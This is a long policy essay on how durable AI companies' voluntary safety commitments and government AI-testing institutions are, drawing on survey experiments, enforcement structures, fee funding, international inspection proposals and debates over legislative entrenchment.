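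Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded those twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company had set a clear capability threshold at which it would stop development, so the central promise from Seoul had little content even before Anthropic's rewrite.

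The White House study (53%) measured disclosed behavior and the Seoul study (35%) measured the quality of written policies, so the higher score does not mean that companies kept their White House commitments better. Each study also covers only one point in time. Measuring whether commitments last would require scoring the same companies on the same criteria every year, especially after a change of owner or a close race with a rival.

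Independent graders disagree less about weak promises than about strong ones, because there is less to interpret. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the EU AI Act, and described companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design. Rost included them anyway because they currently govern the most capable systems. The ratings come from one person, and Rost accepts that others might grade the borderline cases differently.

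### The September 2026 pact

At the end of September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary pact with Trump called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

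An independent auditor and a board committee go further than anything in the 2023 commitments. They also give people inside and around the company the job of noticing broken promises. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the reports go to its own directors. Trump called the pact "morally binding", suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, and said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

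Companies have some reason to report their rivals' failures, because a rival that skips safety work saves money and time. They have less reason if all of them are behind on their commitments, since an accusation would invite one in return. The pact will be easier to assess if the companies publish the first audits when they are due.

### Who can change a promise and who can sue

| Form of commitment | Who can change or end it | Who can enforce it in court |
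|---|---|---|
| Pledge or safety framework | Management or the board | Usually nobody |
| Public benefit status | The board and a majority of voting shares | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Anthropic's trust | Apparently founders and employees together | The company and some large shareholders |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | The foundation, within the attorneys general's terms | The attorneys general |
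| Contract | The parties | The parties |
| Legal duty | Legislators | Usually an attorney general or regulator |

The public cannot enforce most of these commitments. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's lawyers as saying that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. That list does not include the public, whom the trust exists to protect. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, because an attorney general represents the public and has no financial stake in the company. But an attorney general has many other cases and may not want to fight one of the state's largest employers.

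Public benefit status gives a company's mission fairly weak protection. In Delaware, shareholders of a private company need 2% of its shares to sue directors for ignoring the public purpose. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's offering, 2% would have been $30 billion, so going public made the company much easier to sue. Winning would still be hard, because the law requires only that directors balance profit and purpose in an informed and reasonable way. Companies can also give up the status. CNBC later reported that Elon Musk's xAI, a Nevada company, had quietly dropped it by May 2024, about a year after its founding.

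Once a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, investors who lose money can also sue it over misleading statements, including statements about safety. This makes false promises riskier, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace firm promises with goals.

The parties to a contract can change it whenever they both agree. At one time, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had built artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. In October 2025 the two companies agreed, without needing a third party's approval, that a panel of experts would have to confirm any such declaration and that Microsoft would keep its rights until 2032 regardless.

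A powerful customer can also push a company to loosen a contract. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude, the company's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened much of its government business, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic kept these bans in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. Pausing would have put it behind its rivals, whereas keeping the bans lost it one customer and improved its reputation with many others.

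Legal duties are harder to escape than voluntary commitments, but they cover less than companies have promised. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with laws such as California's. OpenAI (2026) says that its Frontier Governance Framework covers the legal requirements, while its older framework also includes practices beyond them. Having separate documents makes the legal requirements clearer, but it probably also makes the voluntary commitments easier to weaken, because a company can change them without changing the document that regulators read.

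### Telling learning from retreat

Companies argue that a safety policy should change as they learn. Anthropic has always called its policy a living document, and a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 could well be wrong for the agents of 2026. But its executives also told Business Insider, as Firstpost reported, that the 2026 change reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. A policy can change for both kinds of reason, so the useful evidence is what the company does around the time of the change.

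Learning from new evidence should sometimes make a rule stricter. If the evidence is equally likely to show that a rule is too strict or too loose, six revisions in a row would all loosen it only about 1.6% of the time, and would all go in the same direction about 3% of the time. Anthropic's record is mixed. It added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and in April 2026 it let the trust demand outside reviews of its risk reports. But most of its changes to rules that could have delayed a model gave the company more freedom.

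A company that drops a rule because the rule measured the wrong thing should be able to offer a better measure of the same danger. Anthropic's risk reports partly do this, because they give outsiders more information than before, but they don't oblige the company to act on it. Google replaced its list with only its own judgment. OpenAI announced no revision of its computing pledge, so it cannot claim to have learned anything from it.

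A company that blames its rivals for its looser rules should tighten them when the rivals improve. Anthropic has written this into its policy, promising to delay a model that could automate top-level research if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. Both conditions will be hard to establish, because leading developers often release comparable models within months of one another and Anthropic judges the evidence. But if competitors adopt strong safeguards and Anthropic releases such a model without matching them, its argument about collective action will look like an excuse.

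## Surveys and experiments on public support for inherited commitments

Members of the public usually can't sue over a broken safety promise, but they can vote against the leader who broke it. The threat of losing votes protects a commitment only if voters notice the break and care enough to change their vote. Researchers have mostly studied whether voters care, usually in cases where presidents broke their own promises.

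### What a president loses by backing down

If a president drops a promise and then becomes less popular, the cause may be something else. A survey experiment avoids this problem by describing an imaginary event and randomly giving respondents different versions of it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if one group approves of the president much less, the version it read is almost certainly the reason.

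Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, told 1,127 American adults about a country that invaded its neighbor. The US president stayed out of the conflict in every version, but in some he had first threatened to stop the invasion by force. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. Political scientists call this loss of support an audience cost. It was larger the further the president escalated before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active people.

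Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in 2016 that when a president backs down from a threat, part of the loss in public approval comes from people who dislike the president making a threat at all. A successor who drops a predecessor's promise would avoid that part of the loss.

Tomz's respondents also learned about the broken promise from the survey itself, whereas real voters may never hear of one. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) cites a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START. Most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. If only the other 17% noticed a broken promise, and they reacted as Tomz's respondents did, overall disapproval would rise by less than 3 points.

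### Excuses that work

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that an imaginary president who backed down lost less support if he said that new information had changed his mind than if he gave no such reason.

In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy and colleagues (2015) repeated that test and added promises to stay out of a conflict. AI safety commitments are closer to these promises than to threats, because they are often promises not to do something, such as release a dangerous model. The president lost support in both cases, but less for joining a conflict he had promised to stay out of than for backing down from a threat. Experiments about threats may therefore overstate how much support a leader would lose by breaking a promise of restraint.

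Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that a president who backed down could avoid losing approval among both Democrats and Republicans by justifying the decision as "in America's interest".

Both excuses would be easy to find in AI. A new model, test result or report of a Chinese advance appears every few months, and any of these could count as new information. A president can also cite classified evidence that voters can't check.

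### When someone else made the promise

In all these experiments, the president who breaks the promise also made it. A successor who drops an inherited promise hasn't contradicted himself. If he campaigned against it, voters who value consistency would punish him for keeping it. To measure how much this difference matters, an experiment would have to tell some respondents that the current president made the promise and others that a predecessor did, ideally naming the predecessor's party.

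Withdrawing from an international organization is a fairly close substitute for abandoning an inherited commitment, because the United States joined most of these organizations long before the term of the president who might withdraw. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports four experiments run between 2018 and 2020.

In two experiments, a total of 1,824 attentive respondents chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for president in 2028. The candidates differed at random in gender, race, experience and other features, including whether they wanted to leave an imperfect international organization or remain in it. Republicans were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who wanted to leave than one who wanted to remain, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely and independents 4 to 5 points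 less likely. The Republican result is the least certain, since in one version it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for inattentive respondents.

These opposite reactions mostly cancel out across the electorate. A president whose own voters dislike a commitment may even gain in a primary by breaking it. Presidents are usually in this position after a hostile turnover, so audience costs are probably weakest when a commitment most depends on them.

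Another experiment, in late 2018, described an economic organization in which the United States had tried and failed to improve its trade position. Some respondents also read a one-sentence reason to leave, such as that analysts thought the organization had reduced national security. Support for leaving was 12% without a reason and 25% with one. The analysis included only 479 people, so the 13-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points.

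But three-quarters of the people who read a reason still did not support leaving. In the 2020 surveys, 65% preferred to stay in international organizations even when these fell short. Commitments seem to gain some public support simply because they already exist, though not enough to stop a determined president. Party opinion is a poor guide to what presidents have done. Democratic administrations announced seven withdrawals between 1945 and 2022, and Republican ones six.

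The most encouraging evidence comes from alliances. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (2021) that Americans were much more willing to defend an invaded country if the United States had an alliance with it. Respondents worried about their own country's reputation and felt a moral obligation to an ally. People can evidently see a promise as the country's rather than one president's. However, dropping a domestic rule on testing AI models would not let down a partner country, as breaking an alliance would.

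### Why hawks find it easier to make arms treaties

Voters and legislators also care who is asking them to accept a commitment. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz studied this with a mathematical model of treaty ratification and a comparison of four arms treaties, without a survey. In the model, each politician's satisfaction is

U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources the country spends on its military, f is the share its rival spends, and g is how much the politician values international influence compared with spending at home. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

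As an invented example, suppose both countries spend 25% and a treaty would cut this to 15%. If both comply, the balance of power stays the same and every politician gains 0.10. If the rival cheats and stays at 25%, the country's share of influence falls from 0.50 to 0.375. A hawk with g = 2 would then be 0.15 worse off than without the treaty, while a dove with g = 0.5 would still be about 0.04 better off because the savings at home matter more to a dove.

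Most senators don't know whether the rival will cheat, but the president has better information. A hawkish president's signature reassures them because a hawk would sign only if the rival were trustworthy, whereas a dove might sign either way.

A dovish president can solve this problem by winning the endorsement of a hawkish defense specialist in Congress, usually in return for more military spending elsewhere. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. Other senators can still believe the endorsement even if they know the specialist gave it in exchange for a concession, provided that the specialist is hawkish enough. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting their treaties ratified. Jimmy Carter came close to a deal on SALT II before international crises made the necessary concessions too large, and Barack Obama secured New START by agreeing to nuclear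 modernization.

Two pairs of treaties are a small sample, and the model does not include voters. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested voters directly in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) and found that respondents had more confidence in reconciliation with an enemy when a hawk pursued it.

By the same logic, a president known for wanting fast AI development could persuade doubters to accept a safety rule more easily than a president known for caution. The cautious president might have to offer something in return, such as faster permits for data centers. That concession would help get the rule adopted, but it may do nothing to help it last. Hawks who have already received their weapons budget have no extra reason to defend the treaty, just as Australian households had no extra reason to defend the carbon price once they had received their compensation.

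### What Democrats and Republicans think about AI

Americans are less divided by party over AI than over international organizations. In a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, majorities in both parties also said AI was advancing too quickly.

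Support for a specific rule is similarly broad. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, 68% supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
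| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Government should review top models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| US should leave an imperfect economic organization (2018) | 4% | 42% | 38 |

The two polls on speed differ mainly in their Republican figures. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that Donald Trump has argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Some of his supporters may have adopted his view between the spring and the autumn, but the polls were run by different firms and used different questions, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind.

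Another survey this year also found little partisan division on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done about the same, far more cross-party agreement than on other issues. This is good for a new commitment, since neither party has yet made opposition to AI safety part of its identity. That could change, as it did with climate policy in Britain.

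### Wanting safety and defending an agency

People who want AI to be safe may not defend the office that tests it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Hardly anyone objects to that goal, and the poll question mentioned no trade-offs.

Agreement weakens when pollsters ask who should regulate AI. In December 2025, Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted careful development but disagreed about who should regulate it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported another Fox News poll, in which 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Yet in a separate Fox News survey, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability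 to regulate AI properly. If both figures held for the same voters, at least 40% would want urgent federal action on AI regulation while doubting the government's ability to regulate it properly.

That distrust also depends on party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The most likely reason is that a Republican now runs the government. Democrats have a reason to doubt the findings of a testing office while Trump's appointees run it, even if it was founded under Joe Biden. Republicans may trust the office more now and less under the next Democratic president. Such an office can have majority support under every administration and still have few people who will defend it when the administration changes.

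In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, so a voter who is angry about an abandoned safety rule may see no point in switching parties over it.

### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

On election day, Curi (2026) described the midterms in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* as the first test of voters' feelings about the AI race. Campaigns clearly thought the subject could win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about AI or the power of technology companies, costing about $60 million by some estimates. Between 2020 and 2024, Tech Oversight had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech.

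Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It reasonably points out that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. But while some candidates warned about AI's dangers, the most common messages linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A vote against higher electricity bills doesn't show that the voter supports testing models.

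The other side spent more and did badly. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs funded by the two industries spent $250 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In the races where their money could have changed the result, most of it backed losers, according to the same paper. The groups could still claim high success rates because they also backed candidates who were sure to win. For example, a group that backs 100 certain winners and wins only three of ten close races has a success rate of 94%.

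Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was the groups' biggest bet of the general election. Public First, which supports AI regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

These losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates over AI, because Republicans lost all over the country. If 60% of Republicans in close races were going to lose anyway, about six of any ten that a super PAC backed would lose even if no voter cared about AI. A better test would compare these candidates with similar Republicans who received no AI money.

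The case for an effect is stronger where a data center was a local issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Residents can see a data center and worry about what it will do to their bills, but few people would notice if a testing office stopped publishing its results.

Public opinion can still protect a commitment even when it doesn't decide an election, as long as politicians fear it could. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported before election day that AI super PACs were already changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. A president considering closing the testing office might be cautious for the same reason, but that depends on someone publicizing the closure.

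## Proposals for durable AI safety institutions, and the case against binding successors

Most proposals for durable AI safety institutions block some ways of ending a commitment and leave others open. For example, a statute makes an office hard to abolish, but Congress can still withhold its funding. Combining proposals blocks more of these routes, but each addition also gives someone a new reason to vote against the package.

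### A testing body with its own statute

The most familiar proposal is to establish an AI testing office by law, fund it for several years at a time and give its director a fixed term. Of these three measures, Lewis's data on agency survival best support establishing the office by law.

The fixed term is now the weakest part, because *Trump v. Slaughter* made such terms only upper limits on how long officials who use executive power can serve. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that James Madison proposed this arrangement in 1789 for the comptroller of the Treasury, who would have served for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President".

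The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what Congress can still do. It could put a board in charge and forbid it to act without a quorum, or require votes from members of both parties. These rules would suit an agency whose power people fear, because they stop a president from using that power. But they would work badly for a testing office, because a president who wants no tests could fire enough members to leave the board without a quorum, and it could then not order any.

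Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, a law firm's reading of the ruling, suggests that Congress can probably still protect the heads of bodies that only investigate and report, like the Chemical Safety Board, which looks into industrial accidents. But protection from dismissal doesn't keep a board's seats filled. Trump's first-term budgets repeatedly proposed abolishing the Chemical Safety Board, and although Congress kept funding it, vacancies piled up, and from 2020 a single member ran a board designed for five.

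Bills for AI oversight still attract sponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a new one in November. An earlier cyber review board was established under an executive order, and the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese hack of American phone companies.

### Fees instead of annual appropriations

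Charging developers would free a testing body from the yearly funding vote, which makes it easy to cut the body's budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a version of this for private auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. Assigning auditors this way would fix a flaw in the September 2026 pact, under which each company picks and pays its own auditor.

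The longest American experience with such fees is in drug regulation. Companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration for reviews since 1992, and fees now cover nearly half of its budget. The law bars the agency from collecting fees unless Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a set level, so Congress can't simply replace that funding with fees. In return for paying, the industry got review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. AI developers would probably ask for deadlines too.

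One weakness of the clearinghouse plan is that joining is voluntary. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose among federal regulators whose budgets came from the firms they supervised. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the crisis. Developers couldn't choose a lenient auditor under the plan, but they could stay out of it, and those most worth auditing might do so.

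A compulsory levy would solve that problem, but later officials could still reduce the funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote. In 2025 its acting director declined to request the next installment, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half.

### Duties that courts and states can enforce

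A legal duty on developers can outlast a government that doesn't care about it, as long as someone outside the government can sue. Campaigners used Britain's Climate Change Act this way against ministers who had left it in force. Private citizens would find it harder to sue in the United States, because federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe that a testing rule is meant to prevent. State attorneys general are better placed to sue. The Federation of American Scientists' list of recent AI laws includes one from Connecticut, as well as those from California and New York.

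Courts can enforce some duties much more easily than others. A judge can easily tell whether a company published its safety framework, but experts could argue for years over whether it took reasonable care with a new kind of model. Even the British climate rulings, which mostly concerned missing detail, came about nine and fourteen months after the plans they rejected. A developer might replace its model twice in that time. Congress can also still override the state laws.

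### Parallel offices in several countries

If testing offices in several countries shared their methods and exchanged staff, their expertise would survive a government's decision to close its own office. American testers on loan to London could keep working there and return home after the next election. A partner office could also keep the closed office's tests up to date.

A country that leaves a shared testing program wouldn't face the quick penalty that protects the space station. The program is also vulnerable in a way the station wasn't, because most of the leading models belong to American companies. A president could press those companies to stop giving foreign offices early access, which would leave the partners without models to test.

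Sharing everything would also be a mistake. Suppose two offices can each catch 70% of dangerous models. Together they catch 91% if their tests fail independently, but only 70% if they use the same tests. Each office should therefore keep some tests of its own, although this limits how much either can save by relying on the other.

### An international agency with inspectors

No domestic law can reassure a government that fears a foreign rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency that would grow out of the existing network of testing offices. The offices would first run joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards, and later try out inspections of data centers. A separate agreement would support the agency by allowing only countries whose domestic rules it had certified to import the most advanced AI chips.

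In one monitoring method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of anyone's work. If a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, an auditor who challenges 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those in secret use.

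The import ban resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Belfield also points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers. But that concentration makes the agreement depend heavily on the few governments that host those companies. One new government could undo much of the agreement by resuming sales to uncertified countries. Countries that build their own chip industry would have less to lose by staying out.

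Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. This would copy the space station's mutual dependence more closely than any other proposal, but China could well see it the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Belfield estimates that building these institutions may take years or decades.

### Duties in company charters

The last proposal would require large developers to write a safety duty into their charters and get an outside body's consent before changing it. This is meant to keep a new chief executive or owner from dropping the duty unilaterally. The closest precedent is OpenAI's arrangement with two attorneys general, which has not yet been through a change of leadership.

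The duty would also have to cover reincorporation, since a company can move its incorporation to a state with weaker rules. The choice of outside body also matters a lot. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. Control of a similar share in an AI company would pass to each new president, and a hostile one could use it to order less caution.

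### One office, specified in full

Suppose Congress combined several of these ideas in an imaginary Model Testing Office.

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Location | In the legislative branch, like Congress's auditors at the GAO |
| Purpose | To find out whether AI models could cause mass deaths or escape human control, and to tell the public |
| Director | Chosen by the president from a list by leaders of both parties; one five-year term; removable only by Congress |
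| Vacancy | The deputy takes over automatically |
| Duty on developers | Any company that spends over $500 million a year on computing must give access to its models, released or not |
| Enforcement | The federal attorney general or any state's can sue a company that refuses |
| Money | A levy of 0.1% of those companies' computing spending, available without an annual vote; a reserve of one year's budget |
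| Publication | A summary of every result within 60 days; staff scientists may publish dissents |
| Partner | The British institute keeps current copies of the tests and exchanges staff |
| Review | An outside panel every two years; no expiry date |

If the companies together spent $100 billion a year on computing, the levy would raise $100 million, the sum Obernolte wanted for the US center. The office sits in the legislative branch because of *Slaughter*. According to HR Dive, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Some legal risk remains. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court's view that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate against private parties, and a developer could argue that the office does this when it demands the developer's models. The design reduces the risk by leaving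 all lawsuits to attorneys general and by not requiring models to pass any test.

**A hostile president** could not lawfully fire the director or leave the office without a head. Placing the office in the legislative branch would not be enough to provide this protection. Trump fired the Librarian of Congress in May 2025, and the law on that post did not reserve removal to Congress. The president could still tell the Justice Department not to sue uncooperative companies, though any state could sue them. He could also stop intelligence agencies from sharing what they know about biological and cyber threats, which would make the office's tests worse. The office would probably survive all this, but it would be weaker. If the president's party also controlled Congress and wanted the office gone, nothing in the table would stop them from closing it, as Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment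 in 1995.

**A budget cut** would require a new law. If Congress halved the levy, the office would be $50 million short each year. Its $100 million reserve would cover the gap for two years, long enough to reach the next congressional election. But a reserve that large is tempting, and Congress could take it in the same law.

**A captured director** is harder to deal with, because the rules that prevent a president from interfering also protect a bad director. A director who wanted to please the industry could choose easy tests and then truthfully publish that every model had done well. This is partly why the term is five years. Suppose each appointment has an independent 20% chance of going wrong. With ten-year terms, there is a 20% chance of having a bad director for a whole decade. With five-year terms, the chance of having one for at least half the decade rises to 36%, but the chance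 of having one for all of it falls to 4%. Staff dissents and harder British tests of the same models might expose the problem sooner, and then Congress would have to act.

**A breakthrough** could quickly make the tests obsolete. If a model kept learning after its release, a test in March would be a poor guide to its abilities in June. The office could test it again, since the duty covers models at any time, and the director could change the tests without waiting for the panel. Extra testing would need more money, and the levy would rise if developers spent more. But if the breakthrough instead let a company with a $20 million computing budget build an equally dangerous model, the office would have no right to see it until Congress lowered the $500 million threshold. This is the biggest gap that any of the four shocks exposes, and entrenching the statute more firmly would make it harder to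 close.

### The democratic objection

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that every law should expire after that long, so that the dead would not govern people who never had a vote.

Jefferson's objection applies even to good laws. The legislators who passed a law and those who want to repeal it both won elections, and it is hard to see why the earlier victory should count for more, especially as the later voters know how the policy turned out. Insulating officials makes the problem worse, because voters who dislike their decisions have nobody to vote out. The majority in *Slaughter* relied on this argument. It also warned that freeing an agency from the president often just leaves it more subservient to Congress,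 which fairly describes the imaginary office.

The objection to binding successors is stronger for AI because a small group of experts, officials and companies wrote most of the existing commitments, before many voters had used the technology. If a rule delays a useful medical system for ten years, the patients who miss out will include people who were children when the rule passed.

Madison replied that some burdens, such as the Revolutionary War debt, benefited later generations, and that having all laws expire on a set date would bring chaos. A version of his first point is the best reply for AI safety. A government that allows an irreversible catastrophe constrains its successors far more than one that leaves them a law requiring AI testing. But this argument justifies entrenching only rules that actually help prevent such a catastrophe, which a rule about hiring software does not. Supporters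 of almost any policy can also claim that repealing it will lead to disaster.

### Can one legislature bind the next?

American law mostly follows the principle, quoted in *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002), that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". Congress can't pass a law and add that no later Congress may repeal it.

But it can make repeal expensive. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising the buyers favorable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court let the banks claim damages for the broken promise, although it did not question Congress's power to change the law. A government that signed long-term contracts with AI auditors would give its successors a similar choice between keeping the contracts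 and paying damages for breaking them.

Posner and Vermeule think the principle that a legislature may not bind its successors should be abandoned. Legislatures already bind their successors in many lawful ways, for example by borrowing money, signing contracts or starting wars, and nobody considers these undemocratic in themselves. The Constitution entrenches rules far more firmly than any statute could. They see no good reason to prohibit only entrenched statutes, which could let a legislature make the kind of believable long-term promise Kydland and Prescott wanted.

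The best-known reply comes from two other law professors, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport. In a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), they argue that if the Senate could forbid its successors to raise taxes, the ban would work exactly like a constitutional amendment. The Constitution requires a much harder procedure for amendments, so Congress can't produce the same effect with an ordinary vote. They later allowed an exception for laws that pass by the same supermajority they require for repeal. John Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky objected that entrenchment would let a temporary majority keep governing after voters had replaced it.

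The critics seem right about bare majorities. Debt and war limit what a later legislature can achieve, but they leave it free to vote as it chooses. And a party that expected to lose the next election would have a strong reason to entrench its whole program before leaving office.

Milder hurdles to repeal are harder to classify. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) lists rules that restrict when members can introduce a repeal, or that require hearings or supermajorities before the final vote. Even opponents of entrenchment accept some of these, such as the Senate's 60-vote rule for closing debate.

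Congress has tried a strong form of binding its successors, and it failed. The Affordable Care Act created a board to hold down Medicare spending and said that Congress could abolish it only through a resolution introduced in January 2017 and approved by three-fifths of the members of each house. That window closed, but Congress abolished the board anyway in February 2018, as part of a budget law that passed the House 240–186, well short of three-fifths. No president had ever appointed anyone to the board. This history gives little reason to expect that a similar clause in an AI statute would hold.

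Most of the designs above don't use formal entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish it from functional entrenchment, in which a party makes its gains hard to reverse by other means, such as redrawing electoral districts or handing decisions to courts, agencies or international bodies. They question the case for policing only the formal kind. This is a problem for defenders of durable AI institutions, because a levy that creates an auditing industry, or a treaty that punishes exit, may restrict later voters as much as a supermajority rule, and fewer people will notice when it passes.

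*A Republic of Statutes*, by William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, describes a more democratic way to get the same result. Some laws, called "superstatutes", become nearly untouchable because social movements win them and agencies then carry them out until the public accepts them. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines this theory. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is a standard example. Later Congresses were free to repeal it and chose not to, so Jefferson's objection to binding successors applies less. The drawback is that public acceptance takes years to build.

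### When the rule protects the wrong thing

Fixing rules for a technology that changes this fast is a concern even for someone with no democratic objections. Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, often 10²⁶ operations. Belfield defends this as a proxy for danger, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and expected the threshold to rise over time, but it may need to fall. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, far below the threshold. Belfield accepts that the scheme becomes much less attractive if progress stops depending on computing power.

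The usual answer is to entrench the goal or the procedure and leave the measures adjustable. Britain's Climate Change Act and the Montreal Protocol both work roughly this way. For AI, the law would fix the duty to test for mass-casualty dangers and publish the results, and officials would choose the tests and thresholds. But officials who can update a threshold can also weaken it until it has no effect. A partial remedy is to let them tighten a measure at once, but loosen it only after publishing their reasons and waiting, say, 90 days.

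Scheduled review gives legislators a regular occasion to fix what officials can't, such as the $500 million line in the imaginary office's statute. A sunset clause ends the law unless legislators renew it. Sunsets win votes from doubters and come closest to meeting Jefferson's objection. They also reverse the effect of deadlock, which keeps a permanent law in force but ends a law with a sunset. Suppose that in any five-year period supporters have a 50% chance of being able to pass a renewal, opponents have a 10% chance of being able to pass a repeal, and otherwise neither side can pass anything. A permanent law then has a 90% chance of surviving the period, and a law with a five-year sunset has a 50% chance. After two periods the figures are 81% and 25%.

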